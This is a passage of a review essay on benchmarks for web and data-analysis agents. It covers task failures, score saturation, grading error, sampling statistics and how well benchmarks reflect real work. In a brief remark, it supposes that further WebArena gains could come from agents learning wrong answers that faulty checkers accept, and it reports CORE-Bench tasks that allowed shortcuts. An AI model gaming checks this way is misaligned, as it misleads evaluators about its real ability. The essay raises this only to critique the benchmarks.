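4. Keep every fee rule whose conditions all match.

Egg and colleagues published a run in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the first two steps correctly but skipped the third. It then compared the fee rules with the shop's details and the day's payments, and returned 32 fees. The answer failed because the correct list was shorter. Near the start of the run, the model had loaded the manual, which explains the monthly conditions. Its code also ignored two other fields in the fee rules, one for how quickly the shop collects payments and one that appears to separate domestic from foreign payments.

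A smaller example with invented numbers shows why the third step matters. Suppose that three rules match the shop and its payments:

| Rule | Monthly condition |
|---|---|
| A | none |
| B | fraud above 8% of volume |
| C | volume below €100,000 |

In January, the shop took €120,000, of which €10,800 was fraudulent. Its fraud rate was 10,800 / 120,000 = 9%, so rule B applies. Its volume was too high for rule C, so the correct answer is A and B. An agent that skips the monthly figures will answer A, B and C. An agent that calculates them from the payments on January 10 alone will probably also include C, because one day's volume is likely to be well under €100,000.

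The arithmetic is trivial, and the code would run without an error in each case. The hard part is noticing that a question about one day depends on data from the whole month. Egg and colleagues found that agents usually followed rules the manual stated outright, such as a formula, but often missed rules they had to infer or combine. Agents also started calculating before they read the relevant part of the manual, and got some questions wrong because they rounded incorrectly or used the wrong list format.

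### Data science on a desktop

*DSAgentBench* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, August 2026) returns data analysis to a graphical environment. Its 275 tasks run on an Ubuntu computer with a code editor, Jupyter notebooks and a browser. The agent sees the screen and can use only the mouse and keyboard, so it has to open the editor, type its code and run it as a person would. In one task, it must calculate battery power × talk time ÷ weight for a set of phones, plot the average for each group and report the group with the highest average. A program checks the final files, with help from a language model on about 10% of the tasks.

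Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best of the models, completing 56.7% of the tasks. GPT-5 completed 29.8% and GPT-4o 24.5%. Two scientists and a master's graduate completed 85.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 63.9% of the single-stage tasks and 51.2% of the multi-stage tasks.

The team read 604 runs and assigned each failure one root cause. Multiplying those shares by each model's failure rate gives a rough breakdown of all its tasks:

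| Model | Completed | Failed at operating the screen | Failed at using the terminal | Failed at code or reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25% | 60% | 4% | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 30% | 29% | 6% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57% | 14% | 4% | 25% |

GPT-4o made fewer coding and reasoning errors than the two stronger models, probably only because it rarely got far enough to make them. As models improved at operating the screen, mistakes in the analysis became the most common reason for failure. The same pattern appeared in WebChoreArena, where fixing one kind of failure changed the shares of failures due to other causes.

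Many of the low scores on DSAgentBench have little to do with data science and most likely arose because some models could not work properly with the interface. OpenAI's o4-mini had the best score on the hard DABstep questions but completed only 2.6% of the DSAgentBench tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 9.2%, well below the much older GPT-4o. The next version of Claude completed 56.7%, and that increase is too large to come from better analytical skill alone.

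The limit of 15 actions could also have lowered the score of the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. It needed an average of 11 actions even when it succeeded, so it may have run out of actions on longer tasks. Raising the limit to 50 improved GPT-4o's score by only about one point, but GPT-4o usually failed at operating the screen, where more actions may not help.

DSAgentBench provides little evidence about web retrieval, since only about 10% of its tasks use the browser. It has 23 tasks on acquiring data, but many of these involve joining tables or reading a database. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 26 points below people on both acquiring and exploring data. The largest gap, 36 points, was in making charts and reports.

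### Prediction contests

AgentDS tests a more specialised kind of analysis, building models that make predictions. *AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-day contest the researchers ran in October 2025, with 29 teams and 17 challenges, such as predicting insurance fraud or how long food will keep. Contestants could use any AI tools. The researchers later tested AI systems working alone and calculated where they would have placed.

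The score depends on rank. If n teams submitted a solution to a challenge and a team came in place r, its score was

q = (n + 1 − r) / n.

A team that places fifth out of 20 scores 0.8, and a team that doesn't submit scores zero. The winning team scored 0.860. The best AI system, a data analysis tool called MorphMind running on Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 0.510 and would have come ninth. Claude Code scored 0.458 with the same model, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.415 when it had to write its solution in one go.

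These numbers do not clearly show how AI compares with people. The median team scored only 0.156, partly because it received zeros for challenges it skipped, so beating it is not very impressive. But the AI tools had ten minutes per challenge, while people had ten days and up to 100 submissions. Luo and colleagues conclude that people working with AI outperform either alone, but the contest had no group of people working without AI.

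The contest was also designed to favour human insight. Luo and colleagues generated the data artificially, hid useful information in images, text and other files, and checked that standard methods did poorly. The AI systems mostly trained standard models on the main table and made little use of the other files. This finding is the most relevant to web data analysis, because a web agent also has to recognise that a second source contains something it needs.

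### Both stages in OpenAI's results

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra has the sharpest recent contrast between retrieval and analysis, because the same models have scores for both:

| Model | BrowseComp | Internal data science tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | 40.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | 30.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.4% | 34.7% |

GPT-6 Astra scored about 51 points lower on data science than on BrowseComp. It scored 10.4 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on data science but only 1.1 points higher on BrowseComp, a difference of about one standard error. Claude Fable 5 scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on BrowseComp but higher on data science, so the retrieval score did not predict which of the two was better at data analysis.

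The contrast is suggestive at best. OpenAI has not published the data science tasks, and the announcement doesn't give the number of tasks, the grading method or human scores. The tasks may be harder than BrowseComp for anyone. Companies also have a reason to keep using internal tests that their current models fail, because those tests leave room to measure improvement. GPT-6 Astra's score on AutomationBench, another test of professional work, was almost the same at 41.4%, so the low data science score may reflect difficulty with demanding professional tasks in general.

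Software settings could also affect the data science score, because OpenAI ran its models in its own research environment or through its API. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reports that the same model reached 99.9% on that benchmark with OpenAI's own software, which preserved its hidden reasoning between calls.

The table has no scores for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, which came out later. We can't calculate their success on WebDS from tests of single stages, because an agent that retrieves and analyses well may still lose information between the two stages, for example by copying a figure without its units.

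### How the weak stage has changed

For the models in the original WebDS comparison, both stages were weak. GPT-4o answered two-thirds of the easy DABstep questions when it had the data, but Browser Use with GPT-4o completed only 21.9% of the easy WebDS tasks. Suppose that the analysis in the two sets is about equally hard, and that success requires finding the data (with probability r) and then analysing it (with probability a). Then

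r = 0.219 / a = 0.219 / 0.667 ≈ 33%.

On simple questions, getting the right data would then have been the larger obstacle. The estimate is very rough, because the tasks differ and r also includes reading the data correctly. On hard questions, GPT-4o would usually have failed even if given every file.

Since then, the best models have stopped having serious trouble finding a single obscure fact. Analysis has also improved, but the scores of 57% on DSAgentBench and 41% on OpenAI's internal tasks are still far below the 91.5% on BrowseComp. Analysis therefore appears to be the weaker stage in 2026, though confidence in this is moderate because the strongest models have analysis scores only on OpenAI's internal tasks, which are unpublished. It is less clear whether agents can now collect complete tables, because the WideSearch scores are for models from 2025.

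Separating retrieval from analysis may also miss the more important difference, which is whether an agent can tell that its answer is right. On BrowseComp, an agent can check a candidate against every clue and keep searching if one doesn't fit. But a concert table with 500 rows looks as complete as one with 533, and a list of 32 fees looks as plausible as the correct one. An inexpensive way to test whether this is the main difficulty would be to tell agents how many rows to expect on WideSearch. If it is, they should do much better, even though the facts would be no easier to find.

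## Score histories and saturation

Much of the evidence about WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web describes agents from 2024 and 2025. Newer agents have nearly solved both benchmarks, and on WebArena they are close to the highest score possible given its faulty tasks, so these benchmarks no longer reliably rank the best agents. This saturation is a separate problem from whether the tasks represent what people want agents to do.

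### How the scores rose

| Benchmark | Date | Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | July 2023 | first GPT-4 agent | 14.4% |
| WebArena | January 2025 | OpenAI's computer-using agent | 58.1% |
| WebArena | by May 2026 | WebTactix | 74.3% |
| WebVoyager | January 2024 | WebVoyager agent | 59.1% |
| WebVoyager | January 2025 | OpenAI's computer-using agent | 87.0% |
| WebVoyager | October 2025 | Surfer 2 | 97.1% |
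| WebVoyager | by March 2026 | Alumnium | 98.5% |
| Online-Mind2Web | April 2025 | Operator | 61.3% |
| Online-Mind2Web | November 2025 | Navigator n1 | 78.7% |
| Online-Mind2Web | March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 92.8% |
| Online-Mind2Web | May 2026 | Navigator n1.5 | 97.3% |
| Online-Mind2Web | by August 2026 | Hark Handoff | 97.7% |

He et al. introduced WebVoyager with a score of 59.1%, compared with 30.8% for GPT-4 with its built-in browsing and analysis tools. A year later, OpenAI reported 87.0% on WebVoyager for the model behind Operator and described most of the tasks as "relatively simple". OpenAI's announcement lists an earlier web agent with the same score.

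The agents' developers reported the two WebVoyager scores above 95% themselves. Steel, whose leaderboard collects them, warns that small gaps between scores can reflect differences in setup as much as in capability. A high score no longer requires a large model. *Fara-1.5* reports that a Microsoft model with 9 billion parameters averaged 86.6% over three runs, almost the same as the score of OpenAI's agent in January 2025.

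Progress on WebArena took longer. Zhou and colleagues reported a score of 14.41% in 2023, and OpenAI's 58.1% was only one percentage point above the best earlier web agent's score. Steel lists WebTactix's score as 594 of 812 tasks, or 74.3%, but 594 of 812 is 73.2%. A score of 594 of 799 would be 74.3%, so the developers may have left out 13 tasks.

Wizwand's *Web Task Automation on WebArena Human*, which collects scores from other sources, lists an agent called cotomi Act at 80.4% in May 2026 and people at 78.2%. The comparison appears to cover only the tasks that people attempted. If those are the 170 tasks that students attempted in the original study, the standard error of the difference is about 4.4 points, so the 2.2-point gap is too small to separate the agent from the students.

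### Online-Mind2Web within a year

Xue and colleagues released Online-Mind2Web in April 2025 to expose over-optimism about navigation. Eleven months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported that the model scored 92.8% using only screenshots. In May 2026, Yutori (2026) announced that its Navigator n1.5 had scored 97.3%, a result confirmed by outside graders. Developers had nearly solved the benchmark in about 13 months.

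The rise in scores is probably mostly real, because people graded the runs behind the highest scores. Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents* says that the company, which is the benchmark's official grading partner, has several reviewers judge each run. Its table shows that Hark Handoff completed every hard task. In 2025, Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 32.4% of them.

The scores call for some caution because the tasks are public, so developers can tune their agents to them. The OSU NLP Group, which runs the leaderboard, asks developers not to train on the tasks but has no obvious way to check. Another reason for caution is that developers pay Careerflow $3,500 to grade a full set of runs.

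Agents that score well on these two benchmarks can still fail many other web tasks. The GPT-5.4 agent in *Fara-1.5* scored 93.4% on WebVoyager and 83.4% on Online-Mind2Web, but it reached the correct final result on only 57.4% of the tasks in WebTailBench, Microsoft's benchmark of less common web tasks.

Browser Use's 30.0% on Online-Mind2Web suggested that demanding navigation accounted for most of its drop from WebVoyager to WebDS. According to Steel, the company now reports 97.0% on the same benchmark for its cloud version, using its own judge. Running an agent that navigates this well on WebDS would give a much clearer estimate of how much difficulty the data work adds.

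### One model with several scores

Published scores for a single model can differ by far more than the gap between the leading agents. Lu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CUAWright*, have the model work only through a terminal, much as Webwright does. *HyWe* (2026) lists scores for several leading models in its comparison table. Together with the results from Microsoft and OpenAI, they give:

| Model | Source of the score | Online-Mind2Web | WebVoyager |
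|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | *Fara-1.5* | 83.4% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | *CUAWright* | 88.1% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 92.8% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | *CUAWright* | 89.4% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | *HyWe* | 74.7% | 85.1% |

The two GPT-5.5 scores on Online-Mind2Web are almost 15 points apart. On WebVoyager, GPT-5.5 scored eight points lower than the older GPT-5.4. A newer model is unlikely to be that much worse at browsing, so the scaffold, the judge or changes to the websites probably explain most of the difference.

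The choice of judge can change an agent's score by more than 10 points. The automatic judge's average error was only 3.8 points for the agents of early 2025, but it is much larger for some newer agents. Navigator n1 scored 78.7% with human judges and 64.7% with the automatic judge, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use scored 69.0% and 57.3%. *Fara-1.5* used the same automatic judge to score GPT-5.4 at 83.4%, so that score may be too low, which makes OpenAI's 92.8% more plausible.

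Human grading also changes scores by more than the gap between the top two agents. Yutori first measured Navigator n1.5 at 94.5%, and outside graders raised this by 2.8 points, or about eight tasks. Hark Handoff leads Navigator n1.5 by one task.

### The ceiling and sampling error

If a benchmark wrongly fails every correct run on a share e of its tasks, a perfect agent scores 1 − e. The audit of WebArena estimated e at about 20%, so WebTactix already scores 93% of the maximum. An agent can exceed that maximum only by giving the wrong answers that faulty checkers accept, so further gains on the original WebArena could come partly from agents learning these answers.

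A high score also limits how large e can be. If the graders scored Hark Handoff correctly at 97.7%, at most about 2% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks are impossible. All seven of its failures were on medium tasks rather than hard ones, so the original difficulty levels no longer predict which tasks the best agents fail.

Even with perfect tasks and grading, a score depends on which tasks happen to be in the benchmark. For an agent with success rate p on n tasks, the standard error is

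SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

Suppose that two agents score 88% and 91% on WebVoyager's 643 tasks. If their results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√((0.88 × 0.12 + 0.91 × 0.09) / 643) ≈ 1.7 percentage points.

The 95% confidence interval for the three-point lead runs from about −0.3 to 6.3 points, so the ranking is uncertain. A benchmark would need about 1,600 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true three-point difference.

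This calculation is often too pessimistic, because both agents attempt the same tasks and tend to fail the same ones. Let b be the share of tasks that only the better agent completes, and c the share that only the other one completes. The standard error of the difference is then

√((b + c − (b − c)²) / n).

If 4% of tasks are solved only by the leading agent and 1% only by the other, the standard error of the difference is 0.9 points and the three-point lead is clear. If those shares are 9% and 6%, the standard error is 1.5 points and the lead is borderline. Readers can calculate this only if developers publish the result for every task, and many publish just the total.

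With only the totals, the current leaders look like this:

| Benchmark | Leading pair | Gap | Standard error if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Alumnium, Surfer 2 | 1.4 points | 0.8 |
| WebArena | WebTactix, OpAgent | 2.7 points | 2.2 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Hark Handoff, Navigator n1.5 | 0.3 points | 1.3 |

None of the gaps reaches two standard errors, and those errors don't account for differences in task lists and judges. Sampling error shrinks as scores approach 100%, but so does the room for improvement. Hark Handoff failed only seven tasks, so a better agent could outscore it by at most seven.

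### Measuring saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes saturation from stagnation. The top models are statistically indistinguishable in both cases, but in stagnation they score well below the benchmark's apparent ceiling. The repaired WebArena-Verified may be an example of stagnation, since OpenAI reports 67.3% for GPT-5.4 and 65.4% for GPT-5.2, and a repaired test should allow much higher scores. The two results are less than one standard error apart if both models attempted all 812 tasks.

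Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by comparing the best score s₁ with the fifth-best s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, S = exp(−R²).

The saturation score, S, is near 1 when the top five scores are within the margin of error and near 0 when they are far apart. Values of 0.7 and above count as high saturation. The standard error calculation uses √n instead of n, the number of tasks, so that very large benchmarks don't dominate the results.

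Using the full number of tasks instead of its square root has a large effect on S. On Steel's WebArena leaderboard, the top score is 74.3% and the fifth is 66.9%. S is about 0.68, just below high saturation, with √812 ≈ 28.5 tasks, and practically zero with all 812. Akhtar and colleagues tested the same change across their benchmarks and found that only 18.3% stayed in the same saturation category, although the order of the benchmarks changed little.

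The index can also miss saturation when a leaderboard has few current agents. Only one task separates the top two agents in Careerflow's Online-Mind2Web table, but S is close to zero because much older agents fill the lower places.

Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 text-based benchmarks using their default settings. The share was 42.9% for benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% for those more than five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more tasks were less saturated, but the saturation formula partly guarantees this because more tasks mean a smaller standard error.

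The team also found no sign that keeping test data private prevents saturation. The evidence is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. The 400 private WebDS tasks could still make tuning harder, even if agents eventually solve them.

Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation isn't necessarily bad. If a benchmark is valid, it may mean that models have mastered the task.

### What pass/fail scores leave out

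Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, argue that much saturation comes from how benchmarks score runs. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the top ten agents are within 3.6 points of each other. None of the 45 pairs differs significantly, even in a task-by-task comparison.

Grading errors on that benchmark are also larger than the gaps between agents. Stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's accepted solutions, while agents adjacent in the ranking were typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. Applying the stricter tests reversed the order of 8 of 18 adjacent pairs, about as many as deleting the same share of passes at random. But the tests also shrank the leading group from 23 agents to five, so they improved the broad ranking without settling the exact order.

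Pass/fail scores also don't reward results above the pass mark. ALE-Bench has 40 programming contests in which solutions earn points for quality. The official scores split the top ten models into three distinguishable groups. When Dong and colleagues instead counted a run as a pass if it matched the median human contestant, all ten tied. Raising the pass mark to the contest winner's score separated the newest models a little, but 89% of the earlier models then scored zero on every task.

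Their alternative is a graded score. For a quantity J such as speed, with a baseline J₀ and a reference solution J₁, the score is

log(J / J₀) / log(J₁ / J₀),

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3. Suppose that a database query takes 80 seconds and the reference solution cuts this to 20. An agent that cuts it to 10 makes the query eight times faster, compared with four times for the reference, so it scores log 8 / log 4 = 1.5.

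Scoring by a measurable quantity would help little with most navigation tasks, because an agent either finds the right item, such as an Xbox controller, or doesn't. Dong and colleagues found no measurable quantity in any of 30 tasks sampled from OSWorld-Verified, a desktop benchmark. Such scoring has more uses in web data analysis, where a grader can measure the error in a forecast or the share of correct cells in a table. But a close number may still be useless if the task has one exact answer.

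### What a saturated test can still measure

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied CORE-Bench, in which agents run the code from a scientific paper and report a result. After agents reached near-perfect scores on its hardest version, the team read the agents' logs and found 15 faulty tasks and 20 that allowed shortcuts. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to reveal these problems. On the corrected 39-task version, the best agent scored 100% and several others missed one task, scoring 97.4%.

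The benchmark still showed large differences in cost and between scaffolds. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. GPT-5.4 at its medium setting scored 94.9% in OpenAI's Codex scaffold but 51.3% in the older CORE-Agent scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in two scaffolds, yet its results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks.

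In repeated runs, agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32.1%, and their confidence was no better than chance at separating correct answers from wrong ones. The same measurement would be useful for web data analysis.

Five of the study's authors then tested whether an agent helps people reproduce results from 20 papers, working with and without one. The work took 2.11 times as long without the agent, and the true difference may be larger because five of the 25 unaided attempts hit the three-hour limit. The sample is small, the participants were not independent, and the team did not check whether the reproduced results were correct.

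None of these studies applied the full set of measurements to WebVoyager or Online-Mind2Web, but cost and consistency would be easy to add. Kapoor and colleagues have stopped adding new models to their leaderboard while they work on measuring reliability. Cost figures also need auditing. The leaderboard's *Online Mind2Web* page overstated costs and token counts because its software counted some model responses twice, according to a notice on that page.

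### Replacing a benchmark with a harder one

Benchmark developers usually respond to saturation by releasing a harder version, which Nadgir and colleagues call "retire-and-replace". The harder version does give scores room to rise again. Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards* lists 86.0% for the best model on OSWorld-Verified in August 2026, but only 20.6% on the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0.

Odysseys may soon leave little room for improvement. In *CUAWright*, published in October 2026, GPT-5.4 completed 77.5% of the benchmark's long tasks, up from 33.5% when it used clicks and screenshots, and GPT-5.5 completed 88.0%. On the hard tasks alone, the rate rose from 3.7% to 85.3%. Odysseys was new in 2026, so developers came close to saturating it within a year, as they had with Online-Mind2Web.

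Replacing benchmarks frequently also makes progress hard to follow. Dong and colleagues examined 57 reports that accompanied major model releases from seven companies. In a typical report, only a third of the agent results used the same benchmark, version, tasks and scaffold as the company's previous report. New benchmarks bring new faults, which developers may not find until agents are good enough to expose them.

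It makes sense to keep an old benchmark as a cheap check that new agents haven't become worse or more expensive, and to add a harder one for ranking. Nadgir and colleagues are right that accuracy is only part of what users need to know. But their proposal still leaves a need for new tasks, because measuring cost or consistency on CORE-Bench can't show how an agent would do at work the benchmark doesn't contain.

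### Saturated or unrepresentative

A benchmark can be saturated and still represent real use. Suppose a company draws 300 tasks at random from its customers' requests, and several agents each complete 97% of them. The test is nearly useless for choosing between those agents, but their scores are a good estimate of how often each would succeed for those customers.

Low scores don't make a benchmark representative. BrowseComp was far from saturated in early 2025, but it included tasks few people need done, such as identifying an obscure television series from its composer's later career.

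A benchmark's scores and number of tasks are enough to show whether it is saturated, but judging whether it is representative also requires knowing what people ask agents to do. Harder navigation tasks would make it possible to rank the best web agents again. But if none of those tasks requires combining figures from two sources or fitting a trend, the new ranking will predict performance on data analysis no better than the old one.

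## Benchmark tasks compared with real work

Researchers have compared agent benchmarks with US employment data, records of what people ask agents to do, and samples of professional work. All three comparisons suggest that navigation benchmarks leave out much of what people do, but the gaps they identify differ.

### Mapping benchmarks to occupations

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks (72,342 tasks in total) with the US labour market. They used O\*NET, a US government database that describes what people do in 1,016 occupations.

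The team built two classifications from the database. One sorts work by domain, starting with 23 job families such as management or legal work. The other sorts it by skill, meaning an activity such as getting information or working with computers, and has 41 skills in four groups: information input, mental processes, interacting with others and work output.

GPT-5 read each task's instructions and listed the domains and skills involved. To limit costs, the team mapped only a sample of 10,288 tasks, drawing from the larger benchmarks in batches of five tasks until further batches added almost no new categories. The WebVoyager sample has 300 of the benchmark's 643 tasks.

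The paper gives two accounts of how people checked some of the labels. According to the main text, two people reviewed 90 tasks, with 90.9% agreement on domains and 89.3% on skills. According to the appendix, three graduate students reviewed 20 tasks from each benchmark, with agreement of 92% and 93%. Either result suggests that most labels are reasonable. However, the reviewers graded the model's labels instead of choosing their own, which probably raised agreement.

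Some tasks also fit more than one domain. Wang and colleagues give the example of building a music recommendation system, which could count as media work because of its content or as computing because it requires programming. How such tasks are classified affects the main finding, which is about how many tasks fall under computing.

### What coverage measures

The team defines coverage as the share of categories that a benchmark's tasks include at least once. If φ(E) is the set of categories that the model assigned to the tasks E, and P(T) is the set of all categories in the classification T, then

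c(E, T) = |φ(E)| / |P(T)|.

The published percentages for web benchmarks match whole numbers of job families and skills. GDPval, a test of professional work from OpenAI, has the broadest skill coverage of any benchmark in the study:

| Benchmark | Job families (of 23) | Skills (of 41) |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 7 (30.4%) | 14 (34.1%) |
| WebArena | 9 (39.1%) | 18 (43.9%) |
| WebChoreArena | 8 (34.8%) | 9 (22.0%) |
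| MMInA | 6 (26.1%) | 10 (24.4%) |
| AssistantBench | 10 (43.5%) | 7 (17.1%) |
| GDPval | 11 (47.8%) | 24 (58.5%) |
| All 43 benchmarks | 13 (56.5%) | 35 (85.4%) |

WebChoreArena uses four of the same sites as WebArena and is much harder, but it covers one fewer job family and only half as many skills. Its developers made tasks harder mainly by giving agents more to collect, remember and add up, which doesn't add new kinds of work. AssistantBench covers more job families than either benchmark but fewer skills, presumably because most of its tasks involve looking things up.

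Coverage is a crude measure because one legal task among 500 adds as much coverage as 200 would. Developers could therefore raise a benchmark's coverage while barely changing what its score measures. WebVoyager and WebChoreArena differ by only one job family, a difference that one doubtful label could explain. The gap of nine skills between WebArena and WebChoreArena is harder to dismiss, although the samples may have missed some rare skills.

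### Which work the benchmarks leave out

Wang and colleagues also found that computing and mathematics, which is mostly programming, has by far the most tasks, although it accounts for only 7.6% of US employment. Management has 1.4% of the tasks, architecture and engineering 0.7%, and legal work 0.3%. The team estimates that at least 70% of the work in each of these three fields is digital, so a lack of computer work can't explain the low numbers. The team suggests that developers prefer tasks with clear instructions and answers that are easy to check.

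Two skills, getting information and working with computers, dominate the benchmarks. Wang and colleagues say that these skills together cover less than 5% of employment, but their figures for the two, 3.1% and 2.4%, add up to 5.5%. Neither share is low for a single skill, so the figures alone don't show that the benchmarks' emphasis is badly misplaced. The team estimates each skill's share by weighting the number of workers in each occupation by how important the skill is there. If the shares add up to 100%, the average for 41 skills is 2.4%, which makes getting information more important than the average skill and working with computers about average.

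The evidence that benchmarks neglect other skills is stronger. Few tasks require agents to interact with people, although most jobs involve such interaction. Of the tasks, 27.0% need only one skill, and 32.6% need four or more.

The mapping is less informative about data analysis. The mental processes group includes processing data, but the paper doesn't report what share of each web benchmark's tasks require it. The 43 benchmarks also don't include WebDS or GTA. The results therefore show that WebVoyager covers a narrow range of work, but not how much data analysis it contains.

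### Autonomy and task complexity

Coverage doesn't measure difficulty, so Wang and colleagues also measured how complex a task agents can complete without help. They grouped the clicks and keystrokes in records of agents' runs into meaningful steps and measured complexity by the number of steps. They applied the same method to parts of each run, so one run can supply tasks of several sizes.

If SR(k) is an agent's success rate on tasks with k steps, and H is the success rate that a user requires, then

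autonomy = max{k : SR(k) ≥ H}.

Suppose an agent completes 95% of two-step tasks, 85% of five-step tasks and 60% of eight-step tasks. Its autonomy level is five for a user who requires 80% success and eight for a user who accepts 50%.

One published level 1 example is opening a section of the Cambridge Dictionary website, one of WebVoyager's sites. A level 12 example is creating a PDF form with calculated tax credits and checking it. In most domains, few tasks go beyond level 6, so the benchmarks provide little evidence about longer work there. Software engineering has many longer tasks, and success falls sharply as the tasks get longer.

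Agents did better at mental processes and work output than at finding information. Recently the pattern has been the opposite, with the best models finding obscure facts reliably but doing less well at analysis. The difference may be because the team used whatever run records were available, many of them probably from older agents. Getting the data also seems to have been the larger obstacle for GPT-4o on simple questions.

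This measure may also exaggerate how much success falls with complexity, because it counts the steps an agent took instead of the steps the task required. An agent that gets lost may take extra steps and then fail, and this would count as failing a complex task. As a check, the team had a language model compare tasks from adjacent levels. The model judged the higher-level task to be more complex in 82.6% of comparisons, whereas guessing would give about 50%.

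### Complexity and realism

More complex tasks can also be less realistic. The three raters who judged GTA more complex than WebDS for Huang and colleagues had computer science backgrounds. They also scored both sets, and AgentTrek, on realism, utility and overall quality, again from 1 to 3:

| Tasks | Complexity | Realism | Utility | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 2.35 | 1.53 | 2.03 | 1.82 |
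| WebDS | 1.90 | 1.68 | 1.98 | 1.77 |
| AgentTrek | 1.23 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1.73 |

The ranking for realism is the exact reverse of the ranking for complexity. AgentTrek, whose tasks come from online tutorials, includes ordinary requests such as finding healthy dinner ideas. GTA's automatic pairing of pages can produce odd combinations, such as the question of whether Derek Hill or Caleb Ferguson has more career strikeouts. Hill is an outfielder and Ferguson a pitcher, so the question compares the number of times Hill struck out with the number of batters Ferguson struck out.

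This is weak evidence for a general trade-off. Agreement between raters was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.3. If realism scores have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points across tasks, the standard error of a difference between two sets of 20 tasks is about 0.22. The gap of 0.45 between AgentTrek and GTA is then about two standard errors, and the gap of 0.15 between WebDS and GTA could easily be due to chance.

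The choice of raters may also matter. People wrote the WebDS tasks after interviews with practitioners, yet the raters found them less realistic than AgentTrek's. A computer scientist may not recognise what a journalist or an economist needs to look up.

### What people ask a browser agent to do

Records of actual requests are better evidence of what people want than ratings are. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) studied Comet, a browser with a built-in agent from the search company Perplexity, where all but one of the researchers worked. They randomly sampled 100,000 people who had used the agent between July 9 and October 22, 2025, and classified all their agent requests.

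Productivity, such as editing documents and managing accounts, made up 36% of requests, learning and research 21%, media 16% and shopping 10%. The automatic classification matched a reference set of 1,000 requests 89% of the time for the broad topic and 81% for the specific task.

The study doesn't divide requests into navigation, research and analysis, but its ten most common tasks allow a rough division:

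| Kind of work | Tasks among the ten most common | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Finding or navigating | Finding products, research information or social media posts; navigating courses; managing account settings | 23.3% |
| Summarising or analysing | Research information, product information, course materials | 15.6% |
| Producing something | Help with exercises; creating or editing documents and forms | 16.0% |

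These shares are minimums, because the taxonomy has 80 other tasks. They also overlap, because one request can combine several tasks, so the 55% that Yang and colleagues report for the ten tasks counts some requests more than once. Each request belongs to only one subtopic, and the subtopic sizes imply that the true share is at most about 45%.

Research made up about 8% of real requests. In 85% of these, users asked for a summary or analysis, and in about 75% they asked for a search. At least 60% of research requests therefore combined finding information with summarizing or analyzing it, even though the agent worked on only one site at a time.

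The share of requests that needed data analysis like that in WebDS is unknown but probably small. The study's label "summarize/analyze" could apply to a summary of an article or to a statistical comparison. Spreadsheet and data editing is a separate subtopic outside the six largest, so it accounts for at most about 7% of requests.

Judged by these requests, WebVoyager's focus on finding and filtering is fairly reasonable, but its choice of websites is less representative. Google's document tools accounted for 12.0% of requests, email for 11.2% and LinkedIn for 9.4%. These make up about a third of requests and usually require a login, but WebVoyager and GTA both exclude sites that need one. Amazon and GitHub, which are in WebVoyager, accounted for only 5.3%.

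### How users' choices affect the data

The Comet figures probably understate the demand for research and analysis. Yang and colleagues count a request only if the agent controlled the browser or took an action in an outside application such as email. They exclude requests that used only web search or code execution, the natural tools for research and calculation. They also exclude business customers, although 30% of the remaining requests were for professional purposes.

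People may also stop asking for things an agent does badly. Suppose 100 people want help with navigation every week and another 100 with data analysis. If the agent navigates well but 80 of the second group give up after bad results, data analysis falls from 50% of requests to 17%, although people want it as much as before. A benchmark based on the later requests would mostly contain tasks the agent already does well.

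The strength of this effect is hard to check for Comet because *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, found no published benchmark results for it. Yang and colleagues mention that a later version performs 23% better and can work across several tabs, but they don't name the test. Their sample ends just before that version was released, so the data can't show whether people started asking for more multi-site work.

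Early users also shaped the results. People who had access before the general release on October 2 were about a third of users but made 67% of agent requests. Perplexity promoted the browser on campuses as the autumn term began, which may partly explain why help with exercises was the most common task, at 9.4%.

Workers in digital technology made about 30% of the requests, roughly four times computing's share of US employment, so Comet's early users match the benchmarks' emphasis on computing better than the workforce does. The comparison is loose because Comet has users worldwide and the two studies define occupations differently. Still, these benchmarks may represent the people who use agents now better than those who might use them later.

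Counting requests also gives a quick product search the same weight as an analysis that would take a person three hours. Weighting requests by time saved could make data analysis count for much more, but the study doesn't report how long the tasks would have taken people.

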